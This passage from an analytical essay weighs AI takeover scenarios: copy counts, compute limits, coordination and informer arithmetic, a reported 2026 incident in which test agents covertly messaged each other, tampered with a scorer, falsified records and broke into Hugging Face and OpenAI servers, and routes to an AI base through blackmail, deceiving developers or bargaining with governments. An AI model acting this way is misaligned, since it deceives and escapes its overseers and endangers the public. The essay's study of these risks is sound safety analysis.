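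None of these estimates is very reliable on its own. But they differ mainly in their assumptions about how much computing power each copy needs and what share of chips is in use, and a middling guess is roughly a hundred million copies by the end of 2027.

### From copies to power

Even if many copies existed, they might achieve much less than their number suggests, because some work does not speed up when more workers join it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. Twice the labour, land and machinery can always make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one result. To get more from a larger research workforce, someone has to divide the problem, keep the teams from overlapping and combine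 their results. Copies of one model may be especially prone to duplicating each other's work, since they start with the same knowledge and habits.

Some steps also have to wait for others. AIs have an advantage here that the number of copies doesn't reflect, because a developer can run fewer copies faster. In the forecast accompanying AI 2027, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing. Faster copies finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, but they don't make a bacterial culture grow any faster, which is the difficulty titotal raised about nanotechnology.

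Trammell's objection applies to research, but a takeover also involves work that is easier to divide among copies. A million copies can each try to break into a different computer or hold a separate conversation. The objection therefore weakens Karnofsky's scenario, in which the copies research new weapons, more than it weakens a scenario that relies on existing tools.

Scarce chips are another limit. Researchers in AI need computers for experiments as well as ideas, and copies working on AI would compete with their own experiments for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expresses the objection with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs. With equal weights on researchers (L) and computing (K), the pace of progress is

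(½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, neither can replace the other completely. Start with L and K both equal to 1, then let the number of researchers grow without limit. The first term shrinks to nothing, and the pace levels off at (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32, which agrees with Forethought's figure of about 30 times today's pace.

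With that value of ρ, an unlimited supply of brilliant AIs could not start an endless explosion in software progress. They could still make thirty years of progress in one year, which would be enough for most takeover scenarios. These conclusions depend heavily on ρ, and any estimate of it has to extrapolate from a world with far fewer researchers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that programmers with AI tools did far more coding but released only modestly more software. Writing code is one step among several, and when it speeds up, work soon piles up at the others, where someone has to decide what to build, check it and make it fit with everything else. This is some evidence that a jump in AI activity doesn't bring an equal jump in results. It applies less to Karnofsky's copies, which by assumption can do the other steps too.

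### Whether the population would grow

Karnofsky argues that even a small starting population of AI copies would grow, because copies that can do skilled work can pay for more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. A developer that began with 160,000 copies would not threaten humanity by numbers alone, but it would have about 16 times as many researchers as the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts as working at the leading AI laboratories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

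Shulman bases his case for fast growth on the history of computer chips. Over the decades covered by the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", computing per dollar improved about a millionfold, while the research effort needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing per dollar for a little over four doublings of research effort, or between four and five for each. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers could grow along with computing, since twice the computing runs twice as many of them. Each doubling of the AI workforce would then lead to several more, each taking less time than the one before.

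Shulman thinks the ratio has fallen somewhat as chips approach physical limits. He expects software to matter more at first, because better software can run immediately on every installed chip, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. He also grants that the process slows if it needs other inputs that do not grow with it.

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on a threshold much like the one in Yudkowsky's reactor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this threshold in terms of returns to research effort. If a 10% increase in effort yields more than 10% more output, progress could accelerate without any obvious stopping point. If it yields less, progress slows even while investment continues. Experts at a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed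 about which to expect.

The financial side of the loop looks easier. Shulman imagined a later version of the H100 that did the work of a top software engineer around the clock. He valued that work at close to $10 million a year, from a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars. The price would fall once hundreds of millions of copies were selling the same labour, so his figure applies only to the first chips. But even Epoch AI's more modest comparison leaves a wide margin. It found that GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that would take $50 to $100 of an engineer's time.

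Buying the hardware is harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. Part of this growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue forever. The world spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, nearly 1% of global output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, fourfold annual growth would require spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. If the world's stock of AI computing kept tripling every year, the 32 million copies in the table would grow to more than 2.5 billion by the end of 2029.

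Efficiency has lately improved faster than hardware. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If trends like these continue, billions of copies would not need billions of chips. So far, all this growth has come from companies serving paying customers. A rogue AI would have to capture some of that capacity or hide within it, which depends on the protected base in premise 5.

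### How close the systems of late 2026 are

Every count above assumes that a copy can replace a remote worker, which current systems cannot do. Epoch AI included this caveat with its estimate of 7 million digital workers, because people can do many tasks that AI cannot, however much computing it uses. Shulman expected a stage at which developers would use thousands of weaker AIs to match one person, for example by having a model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. At a thousand copies per worker, the table's 32 million copies would do the work of 32,000 workers.

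AI research is probably the best-documented case. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were completing tasks of four to eight hours, but people had to step in on more than half of the successful ones. Epoch AI said in October that AI could not yet automate AI research.

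In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Their answers concern particular tasks, not whole jobs.

In September 2026 Anthropic counted about 30,000 of its agents running at once, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. A shortage of chips explains little of that gap. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With the chips running at a tenth of top speed and each copy needing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that is enough for about 2 million copies, although Anthropic's customers use much of that capacity. The 30,000 agents lack the ability to work for days without a person checking on them.

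## Whether the copies would act together

A hundred million AI copies working for a hundred million different customers are not a threat just because there are many of them. In Karnofsky's argument, they become a threat when they work together against people. He does not argue that they would do so. Instead, on Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then works out what would follow.

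He addresses coordination in a footnote, where he suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. That would let them make contact, but it doesn't explain why a copy that received such an email would agree to help rather than ignore the message or forward it to its developer.

Karnofsky's reply to the "balance of power" objection, which expects rival AIs to hold each other in check, works only if the copies would act together. Coordination would supply the attackers and remove most of the defenders. If the AIs that guard banks, laboratories and power grids stay loyal, the attackers face defenders about as numerous and fast as themselves.

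### Why copies might cooperate

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If one copy has an aim its developer never intended, every copy probably has it. Models from different companies are less alike, but their developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, so the models may resemble each other more than any of them resembles a person.

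Copies with the same weights do not necessarily share a goal. Two copies may each want a high score on their own task, and if only one can get it, they are rivals despite their identical characters. Copies are natural allies when they want a state of the world that any of them could bring about, or when one copy's success does not harm the others.

Shulman's scenario is of the second kind. He told Patel that training might produce AIs that would take over if they could, partly to set their own reward, the signal used in training to score a model's performance. An AI that controls its own reward has little reason to care what another AI does with its reward, so such AIs could share a victory with each giving up little. They would also face a common obstacle, since people could shut down or retrain any of them.

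Communication would be easy. Copies can exchange long files in seconds, and each already knows how the others are likely to read a message.

Many safety plans rely on one AI to police another. Shulman objects that this fails if all the AIs want a takeover and act at the same moment, because no AI is left to stop them. He also thinks the plotters may not need to persuade every AI. An AI that hacked the right computers could change the software that trains, monitors and restricts AIs. The AIs would then no longer have to hide each step from their overseers. The argument therefore depends less on every copy joining the plot, but the first few copies still have to break in without another copy raising the alarm. Shulman's later steps assume that the break-in has succeeded and that every AI in the world has been working against us.

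### Why they might not

In the 2022 essay *AGI Battle Royale*, titotal argued that AIs with different goals may be each other's most dangerous enemies, because several AIs that each want to remake the world for a different purpose would stand in one another's way and end up fighting. An AI that expected to lose such a fight later would have a reason to strike early with a poor plan, which might give people a warning.

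Rival AIs could also make a deal. Two AIs with an even chance of winning a destructive war against each other would both do better by agreeing to take half each. But each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement once humanity was defeated. AIs might find this easier than people do if they could inspect each other's weights and predict from them how the other would behave, which nobody can yet do reliably.

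Developers can make it even harder for copies to trust each other by rewarding those that report a plot and by sending fake invitations to join one, to see which copies accept. A copy that receives a real invitation then has to consider that it might be a test, and the sender has to consider that the recipient might report it. Shulman's objection applies here too, because the reward means little to an AI that expects to control its own reward soon.

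In a 2023 experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one copy of GPT-4 wrote programs while trying to slip in faults that the usual tests would miss, and a second copy checked them. The researchers took steps to stop the two copies from colluding, and found that this arrangement worked substantially better than simple safeguards. The experiment shows that people can make collusion harder, but not how often copies would try it unprompted, because the researchers had prompted the model to cheat.

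### What a few informers would change

Suppose that a plot has to stay secret until it is ready, and that one informer is enough to end it. If each copy that hears of the plot has a probability p of reporting it, independently of the others, then the probability that none of N copies reports it is

(1 − p)^N

| Chance that a given copy reports | 100 copies know | 10,000 copies know | 1 million copies know |
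|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

The entries are the chances that the plot stays secret. For a plot among a million copies to have a 90% chance of staying secret, each copy's chance of informing must be below about one in ten million. Large numbers would make the AIs stronger in a fight but would also make it harder to prepare for one in secret, so sensible plotters would tell as few copies as possible.

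The formula understates the plotters' chances in one respect, because it treats copies of the same model as deciding independently. Copies given the same message will tend to respond alike, so the real outcome may be closer to either all of them joining or none. But this similarity also means that a developer can learn a lot by testing a few thousand copies, unless they can tell that it is a test. The formula also assumes that people believe the informer and act in time.

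Once the fight is in the open, a few defectors matter much less. Compare the two sides by numbers alone, and count each copy as four workers to allow for its longer hours. Let A be the AIs' labour in billions of workers, set against 5 billion people of working age, and let d be the fraction of copies that side with people. The rebels are then the larger side if

A(1 − d) > 5 + Ad, which means d < ½ − 5/(2A)

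With 300 million copies, A is about 1.2 and the rebels are outnumbered even if no copies defect. With 2.5 billion copies, A is 10, and the rebels lose their majority once a quarter of the copies defect. With 10 billion copies, they lose it once about 44% defect, and the share needed never exceeds half, however many copies there are. If the disloyal copies stop working but don't help people, the rebels can lose more of them and still keep their majority, up to half at 2.5 billion copies.

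A headcount doesn't account for who controls the weapons and power stations. Still, it shows that the plot is most fragile early on, when one copy in a million might be enough to expose it, and that people would later need the help of a large minority of the AIs.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until July 2026, arguments about whether copies would cooperate against instructions rested mostly on guesses. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published the same day as OpenAI's own account.

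The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent received a program and a known weakness in it, and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

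They did share one service, Artifactory, which they used to install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run in May needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By early July the agents' traffic had crashed the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. The people leading the response didn't realise what the notes were for.

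On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise worked out that it could write messages in folder names. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Their first discovery, made within hours, was a formula that gave the flag for any exercise. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have just submitted it. But the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the automatic scorer would check this, and they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, tamper with the scorer, and falsify the records of their own actions.

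An agent with an unusually large computing budget became the main organiser and issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents divided the work into "lanes", set up mailboxes, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work:

- On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board.
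- Early on July 11 the same agent found that a specially built dataset could make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. Hundreds of agents switched to the new project.
- That afternoon another agent managed to run its own commands on the servers, and the agents began to spread through the company's systems.
- In the early hours of July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. On July 13 Hugging Face locked out the rest.

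About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could show several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

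They relied heavily on AI throughout because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying in its analysis but could not rule out that it had.

### How strong the cooperation was

Nobody asked these agents to cooperate, and most had different exercises. Yet they shared discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some risked their own exercises to get information for the group. For instance, an agent would set a hidden script to report on the scorer, then hand in its work, knowing it would be shut down before it could see the result. One agent promised to sacrifice its target program, then tried to delay. Another pressed it to "honor commit", and the first seems to have given in.

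The sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Agents that had already seen a flag produced by the formula thought the scorer would disqualify them, and recruiters sought out these agents or ones that had almost used up their budgets. An agent with more to lose could be less generous. The agent that first thought of the hidden scripts deleted its own a few minutes before handing in its work, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

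The agents' coordination also failed at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another kept blocking a queue that its peers needed, and they complained that it ignored their requests to pause. After a case of mistaken identity on July 13, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

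OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. If agents adopt goals from messages this readily, they can act together without starting with a common goal. The same weakness might help the defenders. For most of the incident, any agent could post under any name, so a person or a loyal AI with access to the board might have been able to post a convincing HOLD.

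Some features of the incident made cooperation especially likely. About 95% of the participants were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer. All of them had the same kind of problem and the same false belief about the scorer. OpenAI believes the habit of unauthorised communication spread from training in which it had deliberately taught agents to work in teams. The 1,200 participants were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. They had found the board and chosen to use it, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen copy would respond to an invitation.

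The balance-of-power objection is about whether the AIs of rival companies would join forces, and none of this tests that. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised similar message boards, but those boards don't show agents from different companies cooperating either.

### How far this is from a takeover

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm people or escape human control, and they dropped much of the Hugging Face work when it yielded nothing useful about the scorer. They also showed some restraint. When one found email credentials and asked the board whether to write to a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined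 anyway.

The incident is more worrying for anyone who counts on agents to report each other. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but did not report it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. OpenAI had not given them an obvious channel for reports, so agents might be more likely to report if a developer provided one and trained them to use it.

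Even taken at face value, finding no informers among about 1,300 agents is weak evidence that a large plot would stay secret. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no cases in 1,300 independent trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,300, or one in 430. At that rate, a plot among a million copies would produce more than 2,000 reports. But the agents influenced each other, so the trials were not independent, and the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

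The agents also rarely tried to hide from people. They falsified some records, but in the reasoning investigators saw, they did it to deceive the scorer. A takeover would need far more secrecy or far more speed. But these agents went undetected for a long time without trying hard to hide. OpenAI staff had seen message-board activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

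## Money, human allies and protection from shutdown

AI copies that cooperate perfectly would still run on machines that people own, in buildings that people guard and power. Karnofsky concedes on Cold Takes that once everyone could see what the AIs were attempting, people could attack or switch off the few areas that hold most of the servers, and the AIs' numbers would collapse. So the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", which is property they control where they can run servers and factories, make plans and build robots. Because they have no bodies, they would need money and people to get it.

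### When AIs already do much of the work

Karnofsky expects companies to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He suggests several ways for the copies to acquire a headquarters from there:

- They could recruit people by manipulation, deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge. They would give these allies valuable inventions or tips for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. On paper the headquarters would belong to a person, so the authorities might see nothing odd.
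- They could threaten someone in a key position, such as a political leader or the head of a company that runs many AIs.
- They could find security holes in the company's own servers and fake its records. The company would believe its AIs were busy with profitable projects while they used its data centre as their headquarters, or sent money to outside accounts to set one up elsewhere.
- If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory with them, or make a deal with a government.

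Once the AIs have a site, they can use it to earn money and pay for its growth. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs could fit into a small space, perhaps underground, or spread over many sites, some hidden on other people's hardware. Outsiders might notice that the AIs wanted independence and broke some rules, but still not grasp the scale of the threat. Karnofsky also expects governments to hesitate before attacking a well-armed headquarters, though this depends on how the headquarters would fare against nuclear-armed states.

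Carl Shulman told Patel that giant server farms are few and easy to identify, so AIs that had secretly taken control of them might do best to stay there rather than set up a separate headquarters. People would keep supplying them with power, chips and robots while receiving reassuring reports.

In this version, the AIs need no rented property or bank account. But they have to keep up the deception, and the company needs real income to pay for electricity. Customers would still expect working software and correct answers, so the AIs could divert only part of the computing to their own plans without reducing that income.

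Shulman says AIs may disagree about whether to wait until people have built them an army. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model has a reason to act early, and the longer it waits, the more time there is in which someone might find out. The AIs that act early are the ones that would need money and allies.

### When most computers are doing something else

Karnofsky also considers a scenario in which cautious people give human-level AI only a tiny share of the available computing. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would face little competition for server space. Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, earn money, and have the recruits rent more servers. From outside, this might look like a small firm renting computers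 for financial trading, and nobody has to appear in person to rent from a cloud company.

Such a firm could hide thousands of AI copies, and perhaps a million, but not a population to rival humanity's. An H100 running at a tenth of its top speed can support about two copies if each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A million copies would then take 500,000 chips, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, they would cost $15 billion. If a copy needs only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the low end of what GPT-5 seemed to need for software work, a million copies would fit on 15,000 chips costing about $450 million. A successful trading firm might plausibly rent that many. Even at this lower requirement, a hundred million copies would take 1.5 million chips, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

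Companies have rushed to adopt AI since Karnofsky wrote his essay in 2022, so the scenario with many AIs in use describes the present better than the cautious scenario.

Patel doubted that the money would be easy to handle, because opening a bank account takes a physical person and the financial system is full of delays and regulations. Shulman accepted that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national army, but he had smaller uses in mind, such as hiring people online or paying criminals to act under false pretences. North Korea already funds itself partly by stealing cryptocurrency, although Shulman called its hacking abilities puny compared with those of the United States or China. Karnofsky adds that an AI could sign contracts digitally or have an ally sign them.

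In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, tested some of these steps. It gave five models 20 families of tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to 9. Models could rent cloud computers and copy a model's weights out of a lightly protected system. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running for long, and AISI judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat. Their difficulty with identity checks supports Patel. But these models were far weaker than the agents that spread through Hugging Face's servers a year later, so the results are a poor guide to what an AI could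 do now.

### Three conquests

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from 2020, Kokotajlo described the usual reason for thinking that a new AI could not take over the world. On this view, the AI would start in a laboratory with almost no money or other resources. To take over, it would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require godlike intelligence or technology.

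In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that three campaigns of the early sixteenth century refute this.

| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 on landing in 1519 | 168 on arrival in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Ports and fleets of far richer and more populous empires |
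| Epidemic or civil war | Smallpox, after he had seized the emperor | Both, when he arrived | Neither |
| Result | Capital taken in 1521 | Spanish dominance complete by 1572 | Strategic ports in Portuguese hands by 1513 |

Cortés had no authority for his expedition. On his way to Tenochtitlán, the island capital of more than 200,000 people, he fought some local groups and allied with others that resented Aztec rule. In the city he took the emperor hostage and governed through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés beat it and enlisted the survivors. Then the capital rebelled, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. For the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them as well.

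Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising to come in peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. He gave orders to the empire through the captive, then murdered him and ruled through puppets. One of the puppets, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Afonso sought to control only the ocean's trade, not the empires around it. His enemies were better equipped than Pizarro's, and some had more cannon than he did.

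Kokotajlo thinks technology partly explains the conquests. But he doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country far better. He guesses that they would have failed because they lacked the conquistadors' experience of such ventures. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like the conquistadors, and they misjudged what the newcomers would dare to do.

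On this account, conquest consists largely of persuading people to obey. A newcomer wins a small battle, which brings allies, who help to win a larger one. People who dislike their present ruler but cannot easily agree on a replacement gather around the newcomer as the obvious alternative. Kokotajlo estimates that 98% of Cortés's army was native. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. Shulman uses the same history to suggest that human factions pursuing their own interests could do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

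### Disease, and what historians say

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that Kokotajlo had understated the role of disease. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe and Asia devastated peoples who had no immunity, and when Cortés returned to Tenochtitlán, the survivors were weak and the army's chain of command had collapsed. Kokotajlo replied that even a society that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would still have been about a thousand times stronger than its attackers. Barnett's point was that strength does not fall in proportion to population. A state that loses nine-tenths of its people may lose nearly all its ability to act, because nobody is left to pass on orders.

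Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay: small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading three long histories. Disease did not help Afonso, and Cortés had controlled Mexico through its emperor for months before smallpox arrived. The epidemic also killed Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo put the chance that Cortés would have won without smallpox above 10%, and possibly above 50%.

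In Mexico, the timing answers the objection well for the hostage-taking, but less well for the final siege, which came after the epidemic. Peru supports Kokotajlo less, because Pizarro entered an empire already badly weakened by plague and civil war. Afonso is the clearest case, though he held ports from the sea with better ships. Together, the three cases show that a force need not be stronger than everyone else at the start, but they are weaker evidence that a tiny force can bring down a healthy, united state.

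In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* against the idea that the Spaniards faced a single population of "natives". Mexico held many peoples hostile to one another, who were looking for allies and often used the Spaniards against the strongest local power. After the conquest the Spaniards worked through local elites, kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and took a very long time to establish more direct rule. Another critic told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards had toppled two fairly new and unpopular empires with local help, but had done much worse against the Maya, who were more politically fragmented. Kokotajlo answered that an AI able to do to humanity what Cortés did to Mexico would be alarming enough, whatever anyone called it.

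This revision supports part of his argument, since it attributes even more of the conquests' success to alliances. But it also means that the conquests depended on conditions an AI might not find. Capturing an emperor was useful because people across his empire obeyed him. No one has such authority over today's two hundred or so states, so an AI that controlled one government would still face the rest, though it would have many rivalries between states to exploit.

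Kokotajlo himself gave a counterexample. In the 1850s Western powers were far ahead of Japan in technology, yet Japan modernised without falling under foreign rule. He thought this was because the Japanese were not at a disadvantage in diplomacy and strategy. They had seen what happened elsewhere, and people have likewise had years of warnings about AI.

The analogy also fails on shutdown. The Aztecs could kill conquistadors but had no switch that would stop them all. Until AIs have a safe base, their enemies own the machines they run on and could turn them off.

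### Deals with governments

A government could provide such a base more quickly than a network of hired helpers. Shulman suggests that an escaped AI would look for states that are behind in AI or isolated from the rest of the world, such as North Korea, China and Russia if the United States and its allies lead. The AI would ask for workers, buildings and a server farm under its own control. In return it would offer the technology to catch up, and he thinks such knowledge might be worth as much as the planet.

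Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. He could more easily picture an AI posing as a group of gangsters who needed a server farm, and he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse an open offer.

Shulman also hoped governments would refuse such a deal, but he listed reasons they might accept. The AI could hand over some useful things at once, so that the government wouldn't have to take everything on trust. It could argue that it bore people no ill will and that treating its partners well would require little sacrifice. It could also argue that a refusal might achieve nothing, because the leading powers would press on regardless or another government would accept. Finally, it could threaten to kill leaders, since access to enough private communications might let it know where they were at any moment. A leader who expects to die today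 may accept terms that the country as a whole would reject.

Patel then countered his own doubt with the example of Lyndon Johnson. Johnson spent decades persuading segregationist politicians that he was on their side, but as president he did more for civil rights than almost anyone else they could have chosen.

The argument that someone else will accept is a familiar trap, in which each government does worse by refusing if it expects another to agree. But an offer can also give the AI away. Suppose an AI approaches governments one at a time, and that each accepts with probability q, exposes the offer with probability r, and otherwise refuses quietly. The chance that one accepts before any exposes it is at most

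q / (q + r)

If one government in twenty would accept the AI's offer and half would tell the world, the AI has about a 9% chance of finding one that accepts before another exposes it. If as many would accept as would tell, its chance is one in two. An isolated government with few friends to warn may be the least likely to tell, which is one reason for Shulman to mention North Korea. An AI that no longer needs secrecy can ignore the risk of exposure and keep asking until a government agrees. Deals with governments therefore work better late in a takeover, when the AI already has something to threaten people with, than at the start, when it most needs a base.

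Shulman adds that an AI that strengthens its allies needs fewer of them. Better targeting, cyberattacks on the allies' enemies and new factories could quickly make a small coalition dangerous to attack. The danger to an attacker depends on the weapons and on how much of the coalition's industry the AI can run.

### Fodor's critique

In 2022 James Fodor criticised takeover scenarios by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra for skipping over practical difficulties. He raised three.

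Fodor doubted that more researchers, or cleverer ones, would greatly speed up science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and progress has not obviously accelerated. Progress also depends on experiments, good data and the state of related ideas. He rejected comparisons with AlphaZero, which mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a scientist cannot learn about nature by competing with a copy. A reader who defended the takeover argument replied that AIs would also exchange ideas much faster than people do. Fodor's doubt, like Trammell's about dividing up research, is an objection to the idea that AIs could gain power through inventions, and it applies much less to AIs that earn money and hire people.

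He argued next that weapons take years to develop, however clever the designer is. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and a new American aircraft carrier took about ten. Such projects need special factories, particular materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by practice. People hired online could not build a nanofactory in a few months. A killer microbe would need long testing, since the AI would want it to work the first time. The same reader answered that an AI could try many technologies at once and needed only one that could be developed mostly through intelligence, and guessed that going from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots would take between a day and five years. The longer end of that range is consistent with Fodor's argument. An AI that relied on existing weapons would avoid much of the problem, though it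 would still have to obtain them.

His remaining objection is that an AI would struggle to win human allies. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers through presence, oratory and a record of success, and Fodor could not see how an AI would inspire that kind of loyalty through text or video. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on him. Bribes and threats might get some cooperation, but Fodor did not think successful leaders had mainly relied on them. Governments could also freeze the AI's accounts and blockade any territory it held. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls a large state with a nuclear arsenal, struggles to get his way at home and among his neighbours. Fodor also asked where an AI would learn to manage people, since being good at solving problems does not guarantee that skill.

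The reader replied that many people in history have ruled through a figurehead, and that AIs would learn social skills by reading the internet and talking with millions of people. Since 2022 he has largely been proved right about their skills, but loyalty is harder to judge.

### How persuasive AI is now

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford. In their earlier experiments, AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations trying to persuade strangers.

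The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), making it nearly twice as effective. The gap was wider for real donations to a charity. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 percentage points and the AI by roughly three times as much, with an interval from 16.6 to 26 points over a control group. Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might explain the donations, such as stirring emotion and explaining what a gift would achieve, and the AI scored higher on all of them.

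These results weaken Fodor's claim that an AI would struggle to influence people by text. But the conversations took place in writing, where a canvasser cannot use voice or facial expressions. Giving to charity is also respectable and cheap. Renting a warehouse for an employer who will not appear in person is riskier, and betraying one's country is riskier still. An experiment with single conversations cannot show whether an AI could keep someone committed over years, which is what Fodor meant by loyalty.

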